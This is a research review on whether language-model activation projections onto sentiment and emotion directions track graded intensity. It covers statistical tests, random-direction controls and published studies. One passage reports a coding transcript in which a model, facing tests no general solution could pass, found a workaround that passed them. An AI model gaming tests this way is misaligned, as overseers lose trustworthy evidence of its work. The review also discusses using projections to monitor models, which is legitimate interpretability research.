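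Published agreement figures often apply to single raters, but researchers usually compare projections with the average of several raters. Lyngbaek and colleagues list an agreement of 0.34 (Krippendorff's alpha) for the valence ratings in EmoBank. If we treat this as the reliability of one rater, an average of five would have a reliability of 5 × 0.34 / (1 + 4 × 0.34) = 0.72. The cap on the correlation would then be the square root of 0.72, or 0.85. Using the square root of 0.34 would wrongly give a cap of 0.58.

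### Why a high correlation does not show a graded response

If a detector is off (0) at levels 1 and 2 and on (1) at levels 3, 4 and 5, and each level has the same number of texts, the average level is 3 and the average output is 0.6.

| Level | Output | Level minus average | Output minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2 | −0.6 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
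| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The products add up to 3, the squared deviations of the levels to 10, and those of the outputs to 1.2. The correlation is therefore

r = 3 / √(10 × 1.2) = 0.866

and R², the share of variation that a straight line explains, is 0.75. Many researchers would take this as strong evidence of a linear relationship.

Adding more levels doesn't solve the problem. With eight levels and a step in the middle, the products of the deviations add up to 8, and the squared deviations add up to 42 for the levels and 2 for the step, so the correlation is 8/√84 = 0.873. With larger even numbers of levels, the correlation falls toward 0.866.

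*Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) tested how a language model turns intensity words into numerical settings. These settings are outputs, not projections, but the scoring problem is the same. Ten words produced only five distinct typical values, with "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all at 0.50. The Spearman correlation with the expected order was still 0.845.

### Telling a slope from a step

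The most direct test is the within-class correlation, which uses only texts on the same side of the present/absent line. The concept counts as present from level 3, so the jump between levels 2 and 3 in the detector above no longer contributes. The next table shows the results for the straight line, compressed curve and step from the first section, and for a step one level earlier.

| Response | Average projection at levels 1 to 5 | Correlation, all levels | Correlation, levels 3 to 5 |
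|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2, 4.5, 7, 9.5, 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compression | 2, 6.5, 9.3, 11, 12 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Step after level 2 | 2, 2, 12, 12, 12 | 0.87 | About 0 |
| Step after level 3 | 2, 2, 2, 12, 12 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

As the last row shows, the test can fail if the model's step comes later than the line people draw. The jump then falls inside the "present" class and again produces a high correlation. Researchers should therefore look for a step at every possible position.

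Within-class correlations also have lower caps, so some drop is normal even for a graded response. The real differences are smaller within a class, while the rating error stays the same. Suppose ratings across five equally frequent levels have a reliability of 0.90. The true levels have a variance of 2, so the error variance is 0.22. Among levels 3 to 5, the true variance is only 0.67, so the reliability falls to 0.67/0.89 = 0.75 and the cap falls from 0.95 to 0.87.

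Comparing adjacent levels shows where the projection rises. For each neighbouring pair, the researcher can estimate the difference in average projection, or how often a text from the higher level outscores one from the lower level. If the response is a step, that share is about 50% for every pair except the one at the jump. If the response is a straight line and the gap between neighbouring levels equals the standard deviation within them, the share is about 76% for every pair. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% probability takes about 17 texts per level, and a gap half as large takes about 64. With five texts per level, as Karny and colleagues used, the gap would have to be about two standard deviations to be detected with the same probability. To show that the response is flat between two levels, the confidence interval has to exclude any rise large enough to matter, because an insignificant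 difference is not enough evidence.

Researchers can also fit competing curves and compare their errors on texts they did not use for fitting. A straight line has two parameters, while a step has three (the low value, the high value and the position of the jump). The two are hard to tell apart in noisy data. A step explains 75% of the variation in a perfectly straight response over five levels, just as a straight line explains 75% of the variation in the step detector. If the true response is straight but level accounts for only 20% of the variation among individual texts, a straight line would explain 20% and the best step 15%.

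The comparison should include a monotone curve, which may bend in any way as long as it never falls, alongside the step and the straight line. For example, averages of 2, 10, 11, 11.6 and 12 rise at every level, yet a step explains 97% of their variation and a straight line only 67%. Because a step is itself a monotone curve, the best monotone curve always fits the original data at least as well as the best step, so it should be preferred only if it predicts new texts better. Cacioli instead compared linear, logarithmic and power curves using AIC, a score that penalises extra parameters, and found that the straight line never fitted best.

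These comparisons can make an all-or-nothing response look graded, so the test should also examine the spread within each level. Suppose every text projects to either 2 or 12, and the share of texts at 12 is 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% at levels 1 to 5. The averages are 2, 4.5, 7, 9.5 and 12, exactly the straight line in the table. The correlation among levels 3 to 5 is 0.47, so the response looks graded on the within-class test too. A plot of the individual projections would show two clumps with nothing in between. The standard deviation within levels would also reveal the problem, since it is 0 at both ends of the scale and 5 in the middle.

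A direction can also work on one part of the scale and fail on another. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) tests whether a change, such as an increase in number, has the same direction in different ranges. Models trained on labelled images were consistent within a range but only sometimes across ranges, while CLIP models, which learn from captioned images, were consistent almost everywhere. The equivalent test for text would build one direction from levels 1 and 3 and another from levels 3 and 5, then check whether each orders the levels not used to build it.

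### Random directions as a control

A perfect trend on a template may say very little about the chosen direction. Suppose that changing the number x in a prompt moves the activation along a straight path, h(x) = h₀ + xu, where u is some fixed vector. The projection onto any direction w is

h(x) · w = h₀ · w + x(u · w)

The projection onto w rises steadily with x when u · w is positive and falls steadily when it is negative. Every direction not perpendicular to u therefore gives a perfectly monotone trend, and about half of all directions give a rising one. A concept direction for fear would have about a 50% chance of ranking the doses perfectly even if it had nothing to do with danger.

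The problem also arises when the path is curved, as real paths are. The table gives the chance that a random direction in a high-dimensional space shows a perfectly monotone trend, rising or falling.

| How activations change from level to level | Five levels | Eight levels |
|---|---|---|
| Each level has an unrelated activation | 1 in 60 | 1 in 20,160 |
| Each level adds an unrelated move to the one before | 1 in 8 | 1 in 64 |
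| Activations follow a straight path | Always | Always |

Directions found by principal component analysis need extra care. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) points out that the principal components of a purely random path are regular waves. The first is half a wave, which rises or falls along its whole length, so it could be mistaken for a graded response. *From Signals to Trajectories* (2026) describes a related problem in brain recordings, where smooth signals can produce apparent rotations that aren't in the original signals.

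The size of the trend can distinguish a relevant direction from a random one when the order of the levels cannot. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with u, so the projection onto it rises or falls far less than the projection onto u itself. The model normally computes the same activations each time it processes the same prompt, so with a single template there is no scatter and even a tiny trend is visible. Using many templates on different topics adds scatter, and the researcher can then divide the rise by the scatter and compare the result for the concept direction with the results for random ones.

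Two studies that intervene on activations show how to compare a concept direction with random ones. *Don't Ask* (2026) gives 20 random directions the same length as the concept direction and ranks the concept direction's effect among theirs, ignoring the sign of the random effects. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) uses ten random directions and notes that this limits the smallest possible p-value to 1/11, or about 0.09. Computing a projection takes only a dot product, so a graded test can easily use a thousand random directions.

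Random unit vectors are also a weak baseline. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, removing the concept direction reduced the separation between classes about 2,550 times as much as removing a typical random one. The paper attributes the random baseline's result to the number of dimensions, not to the structure of the concept. Controls built from the data are more demanding because they lie in directions where activations actually vary, so they show larger trends by chance. *Do vision models know that three is three?* uses differences between randomly paired inputs. A researcher can also shuffle the labels before taking the difference of means, or use directions for unrelated concepts.

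### Choosing a layer and counting the levels

Testing every layer and reporting the best one inflates the result. Even if the activations were unrelated to intensity, a direction would put five levels in perfect rising order by chance once in 120 attempts. Over 32 independent layers, the chance of at least one perfect order would be about 23%. Neighbouring layers are not independent, which lowers the figure, but the choice of layer can still change the result greatly. In one model that van der Ben and colleagues studied, with one set of stories, the correlation between the main axis of the emotion directions and human valence ratings exceeded 0.7 in the early layers and fell to near zero by layer 18.

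Karny and colleagues chose the layer whose scores best fitted the five trait levels and then reported the fit on the same prompts, while Lin and colleagues reported their best layer, so both sets of results are probably somewhat too high. Tayebi Arasteh avoided this by training on one set of claims, choosing the layer on a second and reporting results on a third. Cacioli could not use a linear probe's fit to choose a layer, because the probe fitted all 26 numbers perfectly at every layer. The activations had 4,096 entries, so many more dimensions than data points that the probe could have fitted shuffled numbers just as well.

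Averaging the texts at each level leaves only five to eight points, and a rank correlation on so few points is weak evidence. With five points, swapping two neighbours lowers the Spearman correlation from 1 to 0.9, and only a perfect correlation is significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. With eight points, the correlation must reach about 0.74 to be significant.

Steps often pass these tests. When a little noise shuffles the levels on either side of the step, the five-level detector has an average Spearman correlation of 0.75 and scores a perfect 1 in one case out of 12. The eight-level detector averages 0.76, which is above the threshold for significance. A significant rank correlation therefore makes it unlikely that the projection is unrelated to intensity, but it does not rule out a step. Rank correlation also can't distinguish the straight line from the compressed curve, because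 both score exactly 1. An analysis of individual texts has more data, as long as it treats texts from the same template or topic as related.

### A procedure

1. Decide on the levels, the expected direction of the trend and the smallest rise that would matter.
2. Collect texts at five or more levels on many topics. Order them by best-worst scaling, and ask separately whether each contains the concept.
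3. Match the levels on length, topic, strong words, punctuation and negation, or record these for use in a regression.
4. Estimate the reliability of the judgements, both overall and within each class.
5. Build the direction from separate texts, choose the layer and token on a validation set, and then leave both unchanged.
6. Plot the projection of every test text against its level.
7. Calculate the within-class correlations and the differences between adjacent levels, and compare a step at every position with a straight line and a monotone curve on new texts.
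8. Repeat the analysis with random directions, directions from shuffled labels and a score based on words alone.

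## Do sentiment projections match human ratings?

Sentiment projections match human ratings fairly well. In the largest test, the projections of whole sentences had a Spearman correlation of 0.64 to 0.70 with people's ratings. A direction built from one kind of text worked almost as well on others. This is good evidence that projections rise across the whole scale, from negative through neutral to positive, but there is much weaker evidence that they rise within the positive half, for example that wonderful reviews score above good ones.

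### Early tests on words

In *Semantic Projection*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018) used word vectors to measure degree along a line between two extremes. Word vectors give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. To build a line for size, they subtracted the vectors for "small", "little" and "tiny" from each of those for "large", "big" and "huge", then averaged the nine differences. They built similar lines for other features, such as danger (from safe to dangerous), and projected the names of animals, cities, professions and other things onto them. For each of 52 combinations of a category and a feature, about 25 people rated the same items on a sliding scale from 0 to 100.

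These ratings are graded, so the study could test whether projections track degree. The median correlation was 0.47, with a range from −0.15 for the cost of cities to 0.94 for the gender of first names. The 0.94 is weaker evidence of tracking degree than it appears, because 40 of the 50 names were common male or female ones. A projection that only sorted names into two groups would also correlate highly with the ratings, as the step detector in the previous section did.

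In a better test of degree, Grand and colleagues took the 31 combinations with significant results and dropped the ten items with the most extreme ratings from each, usually a fifth of the list. The median correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.50. A narrower range normally lowers a correlation somewhat, so the lines seem to have ordered many of the less extreme items too.

Grand and colleagues also raised the overall median from 0.47 to 0.61 to allow for disagreement among raters, but this correction is probably too large. They divided by 0.76, the typical correlation between one participant's ratings and the average of the others', but they had compared the projections with the average of all the participants. Disagreement among raters limits the correlation with that average to about 0.99, and dividing by 0.99 would raise the median only to about 0.48.

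In *BERT Knows Punta Cana is not just beautiful, it's gorgeous*, Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2020) used BERT, an early language model whose activations depend on context, instead of fixed word vectors. They put all the adjectives of a scale in the same ten sentences and subtracted the activation of the mildest adjective from that of the most extreme, for example "pretty" from "gorgeous". They averaged these differences over a dataset of scales to get an intensity direction, which they used to rank the adjectives in other datasets.

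Lin and colleagues later repeated the test with all the adjectives from a scale in one input. They also prompted GPT-4 to compare adjectives, because they could not read its activations. The table gives the share of adjective pairs each method ordered correctly, using the best result for each dataset.

| Method | DeMelo | Crowd | Wilkinson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency (rarer means stronger) | 0.575 | 0.606 | 0.754 |
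| Intensity direction, fixed word vectors | 0.633 | 0.657 | 0.803 |
| Intensity direction, BERT in sentences | 0.646 | 0.739 | 0.934 |
| Intensity direction, all adjectives in one input | 0.673 | 0.752 | 0.967 |
| GPT-4, by prompting | 0.666 | 0.739 | 0.852 |

Word frequency did well because the mildest adjective is more common than the most extreme one in 75% of scales. On DeMelo, BERT's direction beat frequency by only seven percentage points. That dataset is also hard for any continuous score, because 44% of its scales contain ties and two projections are almost never equal. Whether a shared input helped depended on the model. On Crowd, it raised the accuracy of the smaller RoBERTa (a variant of BERT) from 0.645 to 0.748 but lowered that of the smaller BERT from 0.735 to 0.706.

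Both adjective studies tested degree. A detector that only separates positive from negative words could not have passed, because each scale stays on one side of neutral, as from "good" to "awesome" or from "bad" to "horrible". The direction they tested represents intensity, not sentiment, so "horrible" should score high on it along with "awesome". Garí Soler and Apidianaki found that even a direction made from a single pair, "awesome" minus "good", correctly ordered 71% of the pairs in Crowd. This suggests that BERT represents the strength of an adjective in a similar way across many scales. It doesn't show that strength also appears along a direction from negative to positive, because subtracting one extreme from the other to make that direction may cancel the strength they share.

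Work on the sentiment direction in language models first studied polarity. Tigges et al. tested whether models use the direction to classify film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024). Removing it from the activations of every token cut accuracy from 100% to 62%, where chance is 50%. An earlier version, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), reports this as a loss of 76% of above-chance accuracy and finds that one direction captures most of the positive/negative distinction across a range of models.

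Because the task had only two answers, the result doesn't show whether projections track the degree of sentiment. Removing the direction at commas alone cut accuracy to 82%, so the models had gathered sentiment at tokens that carry none themselves. Measuring degree from projections at emotional words alone would miss that sentiment.

### Concept vector projection

Literary scholars need continuous scores to plot how sentiment rises and falls through a story. *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts* (Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2025) introduces concept vector projection for this purpose, a difference of means followed by a dot product. The paper applies it to sentence embeddings, which represent a whole sentence as one vector, here by averaging over its tokens.

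The sentiment direction comes from Fiction4, a collection of 6,300 sentences and lines of verse from Ernest Hemingway, Sylvia Plath, Hans Christian Andersen and Danish hymns. The training set was small, with 204 sentences that people had rated 7 or higher and 168 rated 3 or lower. On the remaining sentences, the projection had a Spearman correlation of 0.66 with the ratings, while two tools based on word lists reached 0.49 and 0.50. On EmoBank, which was not used to build the direction, the projection reached 0.67 and the word-list tools reached 0.43 and 0.46.

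The projections correlate with human ratings at 0.66, slightly above the 0.63 correlation between individual raters. This is still below the maximum possible correlation with the average of two raters, which is about 0.88.

The make-up of the test set gives some evidence about the middle of the scale. The 372 training sentences were 40% of all those with extreme ratings, so only about 560 extreme sentences remained among the roughly 5,900 in the test. The other 91% had ratings between 3 and 7. Suppose the projection only picked out the two extremes and was flat in between. The highest Spearman correlation that such a score can reach is

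√(1 − p₁³ − p₂³ − p₃³)

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of sentences at its three levels. With shares of about 4%, 91% and 5%, this comes to 0.5, or somewhat more if many sentences have exactly the same rating. The observed 0.66 is well above that, so the projection probably puts sentences between 3 and 7 in some order. That order could still be crude. A single step at neutral, with mildly negative sentences on one side and mildly positive ones on the other, could produce a correlation of up to about 0.87.

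In the same study, Lyngbaek and colleagues tested a classifier that labels each sentence positive, neutral or negative, and turned its confidence into a score. These crude scores clustered around three values, a distribution they call "pseudo-trinary", yet they correlated with human ratings at 0.60 on Fiction4 and 0.65 on EmoBank. Lyngbaek and colleagues later reported that on Facebook posts, the classifier's scores had a higher correlation with the ratings than the projection did (0.74 versus 0.68).

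The projection's scores are spread much more smoothly, and their distribution looks more like that of human ratings, which makes them better suited to plotting sentiment over a story. But a smooth spread alone isn't evidence of a graded response, because a step with enough random scatter also produces one.

### Sentiment across corpora

Lyngbaek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a direction built from one kind of text works on another. They used 19,257 sentences from EmoBank, Fiction4 and a set of Facebook posts. They built a direction from the extreme sentences of each corpus and used each direction to score all three corpora.

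| Scored corpus | Direction from Fiction4 | Direction from EmoBank | Direction from Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction4 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| EmoBank | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Facebook | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Changing the texts used to build the direction lowered the correlation with human ratings by at most 0.04. A direction built partly from nineteenth-century Danish hymns ordered Facebook posts almost as well as one built from Facebook posts, so it is unlikely that the directions mainly pick up the topics or style of one corpus. Genre made more difference, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.72 for Plath's poetry and 0.55 to 0.63 for the essays and travel guides in EmoBank.

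They also built directions for arousal, where "ecstatic" scores higher than "serene", and for dominance, the sense of being in control, where "angry" scores higher than "helpless". The next table shows the correlations on sentences not used to build the directions, along with the agreement among raters (Krippendorff's alpha). The caps are rough estimates from the attenuation formula. They use alpha as the reliability of one rater and a count of two raters per sentence for Fiction4, although some sentences had three.

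| Ratings | Raters per sentence | Agreement | Approximate cap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmoBank, valence | 10 | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| EmoBank, arousal | 10 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| EmoBank, dominance | 10 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Facebook, valence | 2 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Facebook, arousal | 2 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Fiction4, valence | 2 or 3 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

EmoBank's raters agreed much less than those for the Facebook posts, but there were ten of them, so the caps on the correlations are similar. Disagreement among raters therefore explains only part of the gap between the valence correlations and 1, and very little of the poor result for arousal on EmoBank. The arousal result may be better on Facebook because people mark excitement in posts with capitals and exclamation marks, which a model could easily detect. EmoBank's sentences may also differ too little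 in arousal for a noisy projection to rank them.

Arousal is also harder to predict from single words. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (Plisiecki, 2026) fitted directions to the ratings of 13,915 words, using fixed word vectors and the full range of ratings instead of two extreme groups. The correlation with the ratings was 0.73 for valence, 0.67 for dominance and 0.58 for arousal, so the use of extreme groups is unlikely to fully explain why arousal is harder to predict. Words at the high end of the arousal direction included "rage", "terrifying" and "kidnapping", and words at the low end included "drawer", "container" and "meadow". A direction like this partly separates words by topic, which could mislead anyone using it to compare a calm and a frantic account of the same event.

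### Neutral sentences and the banana shape

Concept vector projection assumes that neutral sentences lie on a straight line between the extremes. To check this, Lyngbaek and colleagues averaged the positions of the neutral sentences, defined as those rated within one standard deviation of the average rating. They split this average position into a distance along the line and a remainder at right angles to the line, and called the remainder the neutral component. In the earlier example, the point on the line closest to the mild group at (9, 2) is the midpoint, (5, 5), so the remainder is (4, −3).

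Lyngbaek and colleagues plotted the Fiction4 sentences with sentiment on one axis and the neutral component on the other. The points formed a curved band, with negative and positive sentences at the two ends and neutral ones in the middle. The researchers conclude that the sentiment axis is a good approximation but misses some of the meaning of neutral sentences.

Part of this picture follows from the method. The neutral component points from the line through the negative and positive averages towards the neutral average, so the neutral group must score higher on it than either extreme unless all three averages fall on one line. Lyngbaek and colleagues also found that the negative-to-positive direction was closer to the negative-to-neutral and neutral-to-positive directions than these were to each other, which is true of any triangle. The three directions were strongly aligned, which suggests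 that the bend at the neutral average is shallow, but the plot rescales both axes and so doesn't show the bend's true proportions.

A shallow bend has little effect on the order of mild sentences. Suppose five equally spaced levels of sentiment lie along an arc that covers a third of a circle. Their projections onto the straight line between the ends, scaled to run from 0 to 10, would be 0, 2.1, 5, 7.9 and 10. The order is correct, but the steps next to neutral are 2.9 and the outer steps are 2.1. The difference between neutral and mildly positive would therefore look larger than an equal difference between mildly and strongly positive. The order would reverse near the ends only if the arc covered more than half a circle.

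The bend can also make individual sentences harder to tell apart. The projection ignores the neutral component, so a neutral description and a sentence that mixes praise with complaint can get the same middling score, even if the model represents them quite differently. Distinguishing them would require reporting the second coordinate as well.

It is unclear what the neutral component represents. It may reflect arousal, which also separates neutral sentences from both extremes. In EmoBank, sentences further from neutral in either direction tended to have higher arousal, in both the human ratings and the projected scores. If the component does reflect arousal, the model would store the sign of a feeling and its strength partly in separate directions. Comparing the neutral component with the arousal direction would be a simple way to check.

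All these results come from one 278-million-parameter model trained to judge whether sentences have similar meanings. It produces a single vector per sentence, whereas a chat model has activations for every token at every layer, and these may behave differently.

The larger limitation is that the main correlations cover the whole scale and aren't reported separately for positive and negative sentences. If the ratings in a corpus followed a bell curve, a score with only three levels (negative, neutral and positive, divided at one standard deviation below and above the mean) could reach a Spearman correlation of 0.82. That is higher than any of the observed values, so the 2026 correlations alone don't show whether the projection rises within the positive or negative group. The individual ratings and projections already exist, so computing the correlations within each group would take little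 extra work.

### A valence axis from nine stories

Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, studied the activations of 14 language models, from 560 million to 32 billion parameters. They built their direction without human ratings, from nine very short stories they wrote, one for each of eight emotions and one neutral. In the story for joy, an acceptance letter arrives unexpectedly, and in the one for disgust, someone finds leftovers covered in green fuzz.

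A language model paraphrased each of the nine stories 50 times. Radwan and colleagues averaged the last-token activations of each story's paraphrases at the next-to-last layer, then took the first principal component of the nine averages. This valence axis accounted for 41 to 58% of the variation among the averages, depending on the model.

They tested the axis on both sorting and graded ratings, mainly with Qwen3-4B. For sorting, the table gives the AUC, the chance that a random positive text scores above a random negative one.

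| Test | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | Positive or negative | AUC 0.832 |
| Yelp reviews | Positive or negative | AUC 0.938 |
| EmoBank sentences | Graded valence | Correlation 0.49 |
| Single words | Graded valence | Correlation 0.70 |
| Descriptions of 28 videos | Graded valence | Correlation 0.94 |

The paper describes the result for sorting film reviews as nearly equal to that of a classifier trained on 5,000 labelled sentences, which scored 0.837. But its supplement also gives a score of 0.951 for a classifier trained on 5,000 labels, so the comparison is uncertain.

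On EmoBank, the axis did noticeably worse than concept vector projection, which reached at least 0.66 even with directions from other corpora. The two studies used different models, projected different tokens and derived their directions from different texts, so we can't tell which of these differences caused the gap. Nine stories may be too few to separate valence from the other ways the stories differ.

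The correlation of 0.94 is the hardest result to interpret, although it looks like the best evidence that projections track degree. Radwan and colleagues projected written descriptions of the videos and compared the projections with the average ratings of 123 viewers. The videos belonged to the same nine emotion categories as the stories, with only three or four videos in each. An axis could therefore correlate very highly with the ratings by putting the nine categories in the right order, even if it couldn't distinguish a mildly joyful video from an intensely joyful one.

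The result also depended heavily on the model. Mistral-7B and all six sizes of Qwen3 scored at least 0.93, while the two Gemma models scored 0.81 and 0.72. Pythia, TinyLlama and BLOOM, which are older and small, scored only 0.28, 0.13 and 0.03. Size had little effect within Qwen3, where even the 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 0.93.

The "saturation" in the paper's title concerns classifiers that recognise emotions from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, not projections levelling off at high intensity. Radwan and colleagues tried 25 ways of training these classifiers to match the valence axis. None significantly improved accuracy, and 16 significantly reduced it. They argue that the classifiers had already learned the axis from the emotion labels, so further training towards it only distorted what they had learned.

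The same method failed for arousal in text. When directions were built from nine stories written to differ in arousal, the correlation with graded ratings was at most 0.06 on EmoBank and 0.18 for single words. Directions built from people's arousal ratings reached 0.36 and 0.58 on the same kinds of material, in other models. Text therefore contains graded information about arousal, and when a direction doesn't follow a concept's intensity, the cause may be how researchers built the direction rather than the concept itself.

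## Do emotion directions follow the seriousness of a situation?

In the few cases that researchers have tested, projections onto emotion directions change with the seriousness of a situation. As the painkiller dose in a message rises from safe to dangerous, the projection onto an "afraid" direction rises and the projection onto a "calm" direction falls. The message names no emotion and its wording barely changes, so strong words can't explain the trend. But the evidence comes from a handful of sentences in two models, and the projections may follow the size of the number, the danger or the tone of the coming reply instead of fear. Most other work on emotion directions has tested how the directions are arranged, or how well they separate one kind of text from another.

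### How Anthropic built 171 emotion directions

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion, using 171 emotion words such as "afraid" and "worthless". For each emotion, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or a harsh restaurant review, which made 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in total. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so each story had to convey the feeling through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue and thoughts.

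They averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. The direction for an emotion is the average over its own stories minus the average over all emotions:

v(afraid) = μ(afraid) − μ(all emotions)

They then removed the axes along which neutral dialogues vary most, as described earlier.

Unlike the sentiment directions in the previous section, which run from one extreme to the other, the "afraid" direction has no opposite. The method subtracts the average across emotional stories, which removes whatever the 171 emotions have in common, possibly including how emotional a text is in general. The stories also aren't graded by intensity.

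### The dose test

For the graded test, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote six scenarios in which only a number changes. The best known is "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", with X running from safe to dangerous doses. They gave the model each sentence as a user's message and recorded its activations about two-thirds of the way through its layers, at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. They then plotted the cosine similarity between these activations and the directions for "afraid", "happy", "sad" and "calm".

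The paper presents the result as curves, without correlation coefficients or a comparison with random directions. That comparison matters because random directions often show perfect trends on a single template too. The curves support the paper's intended point, that the directions follow the meaning of a prompt rather than its surface features, but they are weaker evidence about how the projections change as a situation becomes more serious.

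The danger of Tylenol doesn't grow evenly with the dose. For adults, 500 and 1,000 mg are both ordinary doses, and the usual daily limit is 4,000 mg. A projection that followed danger should barely change between 500 and 1,000 mg, then rise steeply somewhere above the limit. A steady rise from 500 mg would fit the size of the number better. The rank correlation would be perfect in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at the shape of the curve.

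A second experiment compared two doses of Tylenol, 1,000 and 8,000 mg, layer by layer. In each prompt, the user reports feeling great after taking the dose and asks for help getting more. In the early layers, the projection onto "terrified" showed no systematic difference between the doses. In later layers it was higher for 8,000 mg, already on the tokens of the user's message, and the difference was largest at the colon before the reply. The digits 1 and 8 alone therefore don't produce the difference, and the model has to combine the number with its context. With only two doses, the experiment can't show whether the projection rises gradually with the dose or jumps at some threshold.

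The projections are read at the colon just before the reply, so the rise in "afraid" may partly reflect how alarmed the reply will be. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's mood differs from the mood one would expect of the reply. Projections at the colon correlated at 0.87 with projections during the reply, compared with 0.59 for projections at the end of the user's message. If a model answers normally up to some dose and gives a warning above it, the tone of its reply changes only once, so the projection at the colon could jump at that dose even if the model's estimate of the danger rises gradually.

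Longer transcripts offer more realistic but less controlled evidence. In one coding task, the tests set a time limit that no general solution could meet. The projection onto "desperate" rose as the model's attempts kept failing and fell after it found a workaround that passed the tests. The situation gets worse with each failure, but nobody rated how much worse, and the text changes in many other ways.

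Sofroniew and colleagues suggest using such projections to monitor models for extreme emotions. For this to work, the projections would have to measure degree and have a stable zero point. When the researchers compared Claude before and after the training that turns it into an assistant, projections had shifted toward emotions such as "brooding" and "gloomy" and away from "playful" and "enthusiastic". The shifts were similar for neutral and emotionally charged prompts (correlation 0.90). An alarm threshold chosen on one version of a model could therefore be too high or too low for the next, even if projections rank situations in the same order in both.

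### The replication in Llama

*Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) repeated the procedure on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, with the same 171 emotions and the same number of stories. The six templates include Tylenol doses from 500 to 8,000 mg and, according to Hong's blog post *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, the number of hours someone has gone without food or drink. The projection onto the "afraid" direction rises with both the dose and the hours in Llama, as it does in Claude.

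Hong also scored the 24 trends, one for each combination of six templates and four emotions. The trend had the expected sign in 19 cases, and the Spearman correlation exceeded 0.7 in absolute value in 20. Hong counts both results as successes, against minimums of 17 and 12 respectively.

Five trends lacked the expected sign but only four were weak, so between one and five trends were strong and ran in the wrong direction. Between 15 and 19 trends were therefore both strong and in the expected direction.

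The signs are better evidence than the count of strong correlations. Unrelated directions and steps can easily produce strong correlations too, but an unrelated direction would get only about half the signs right. If the 24 signs were independent coin flips, 19 or more would be correct about once in 300 attempts. But they aren't independent, because all four emotions in a template use the same activations, and directions for opposite emotions tend to point away from each other. A fall in "calm" therefore often comes with a rise in "afraid". In the extreme case, a single coin flip would settle all four signs in a template, and the chance of at least 19 correct signs would be 7 in 64, or 11%. The true chance probably lies between these two figures.

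Hong's report also mislabels its readings as cosine similarities. They run from about −1.5 to 2.0, but cosines must lie between −1 and 1. Claude's readings run only from about −0.08 to 0.08, and Hong attributes Llama's wider range to the length of its activations. That explanation would make sense only if the values were projections, because cosines don't depend on length. The trends within a template would probably remain if the readings were converted to cosines, since activations for nearly identical sentences should have similar lengths. The sizes of the readings can't be compared between the two models.

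Both studies also compared projections with the model's preferences. The model chose between pairs of 64 activities, from helping people to committing fraud, and its choices were turned into a score for each activity. In Claude, the score correlated at 0.71 with the projection onto "blissful" and at −0.74 with the projection onto "hostile". In Llama, the correlations were 0.70 for "content" and −0.71 for "hostile". Although the scores are graded, the activities come from eight categories that differ greatly in appeal, so the correlations could come mainly from differences between pleasant and unpleasant categories. Neither study reports correlations within categories.

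The directions gave similar readings in the two models, but adding them to the activations had opposite effects. Steering with an emotion whose projection rose with preference scores tended to raise those scores in Claude (correlation 0.85) and lower them in Llama (correlation −0.96). Hong suggests that positive emotions made Llama reject unsafe activities more strongly, which lowered the average.

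### Replications of the geometry

Two other replications tested how the emotion directions are arranged. Van der Ben and colleagues built directions in Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B from nine stories per emotion. At the best layer, the main axis of variation among the directions correlated with human valence ratings at 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, compared with 0.81 in Claude. Hollowell's *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) used a version of Gemma 2 27B without chat training and a full set of 205,200 new stories written by Claude. The correlation was 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal, although the arousal result held only in later layers and when the analysis included all 171 emotions.

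These correlations compare different emotions. They show, for instance, that "terrified" lies nearer the negative end of the valence axis than "cheerful" does, but not whether a terrifying text projects further onto the "afraid" direction than a mildly worrying one. A model could arrange emotions just as people do and still respond to each emotion in a text as simply present or absent.

Hollowell's measurements do bear on one theory of degree, Olah's "intensity as scaling". The "afraid" and "terrified" directions in Gemma have a cosine similarity of 0.933, so they are nearly the same direction, and the theory predicts that the vector for "terrified" should be longer before scaling. Measured from the average over all emotions, the average "terrified" story projects onto the "afraid" direction at

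0.933 × length of "terrified"

while the average "afraid" story projects at the full length of "afraid". The terrified stories would therefore score higher only if their vector were at least 7% longer.

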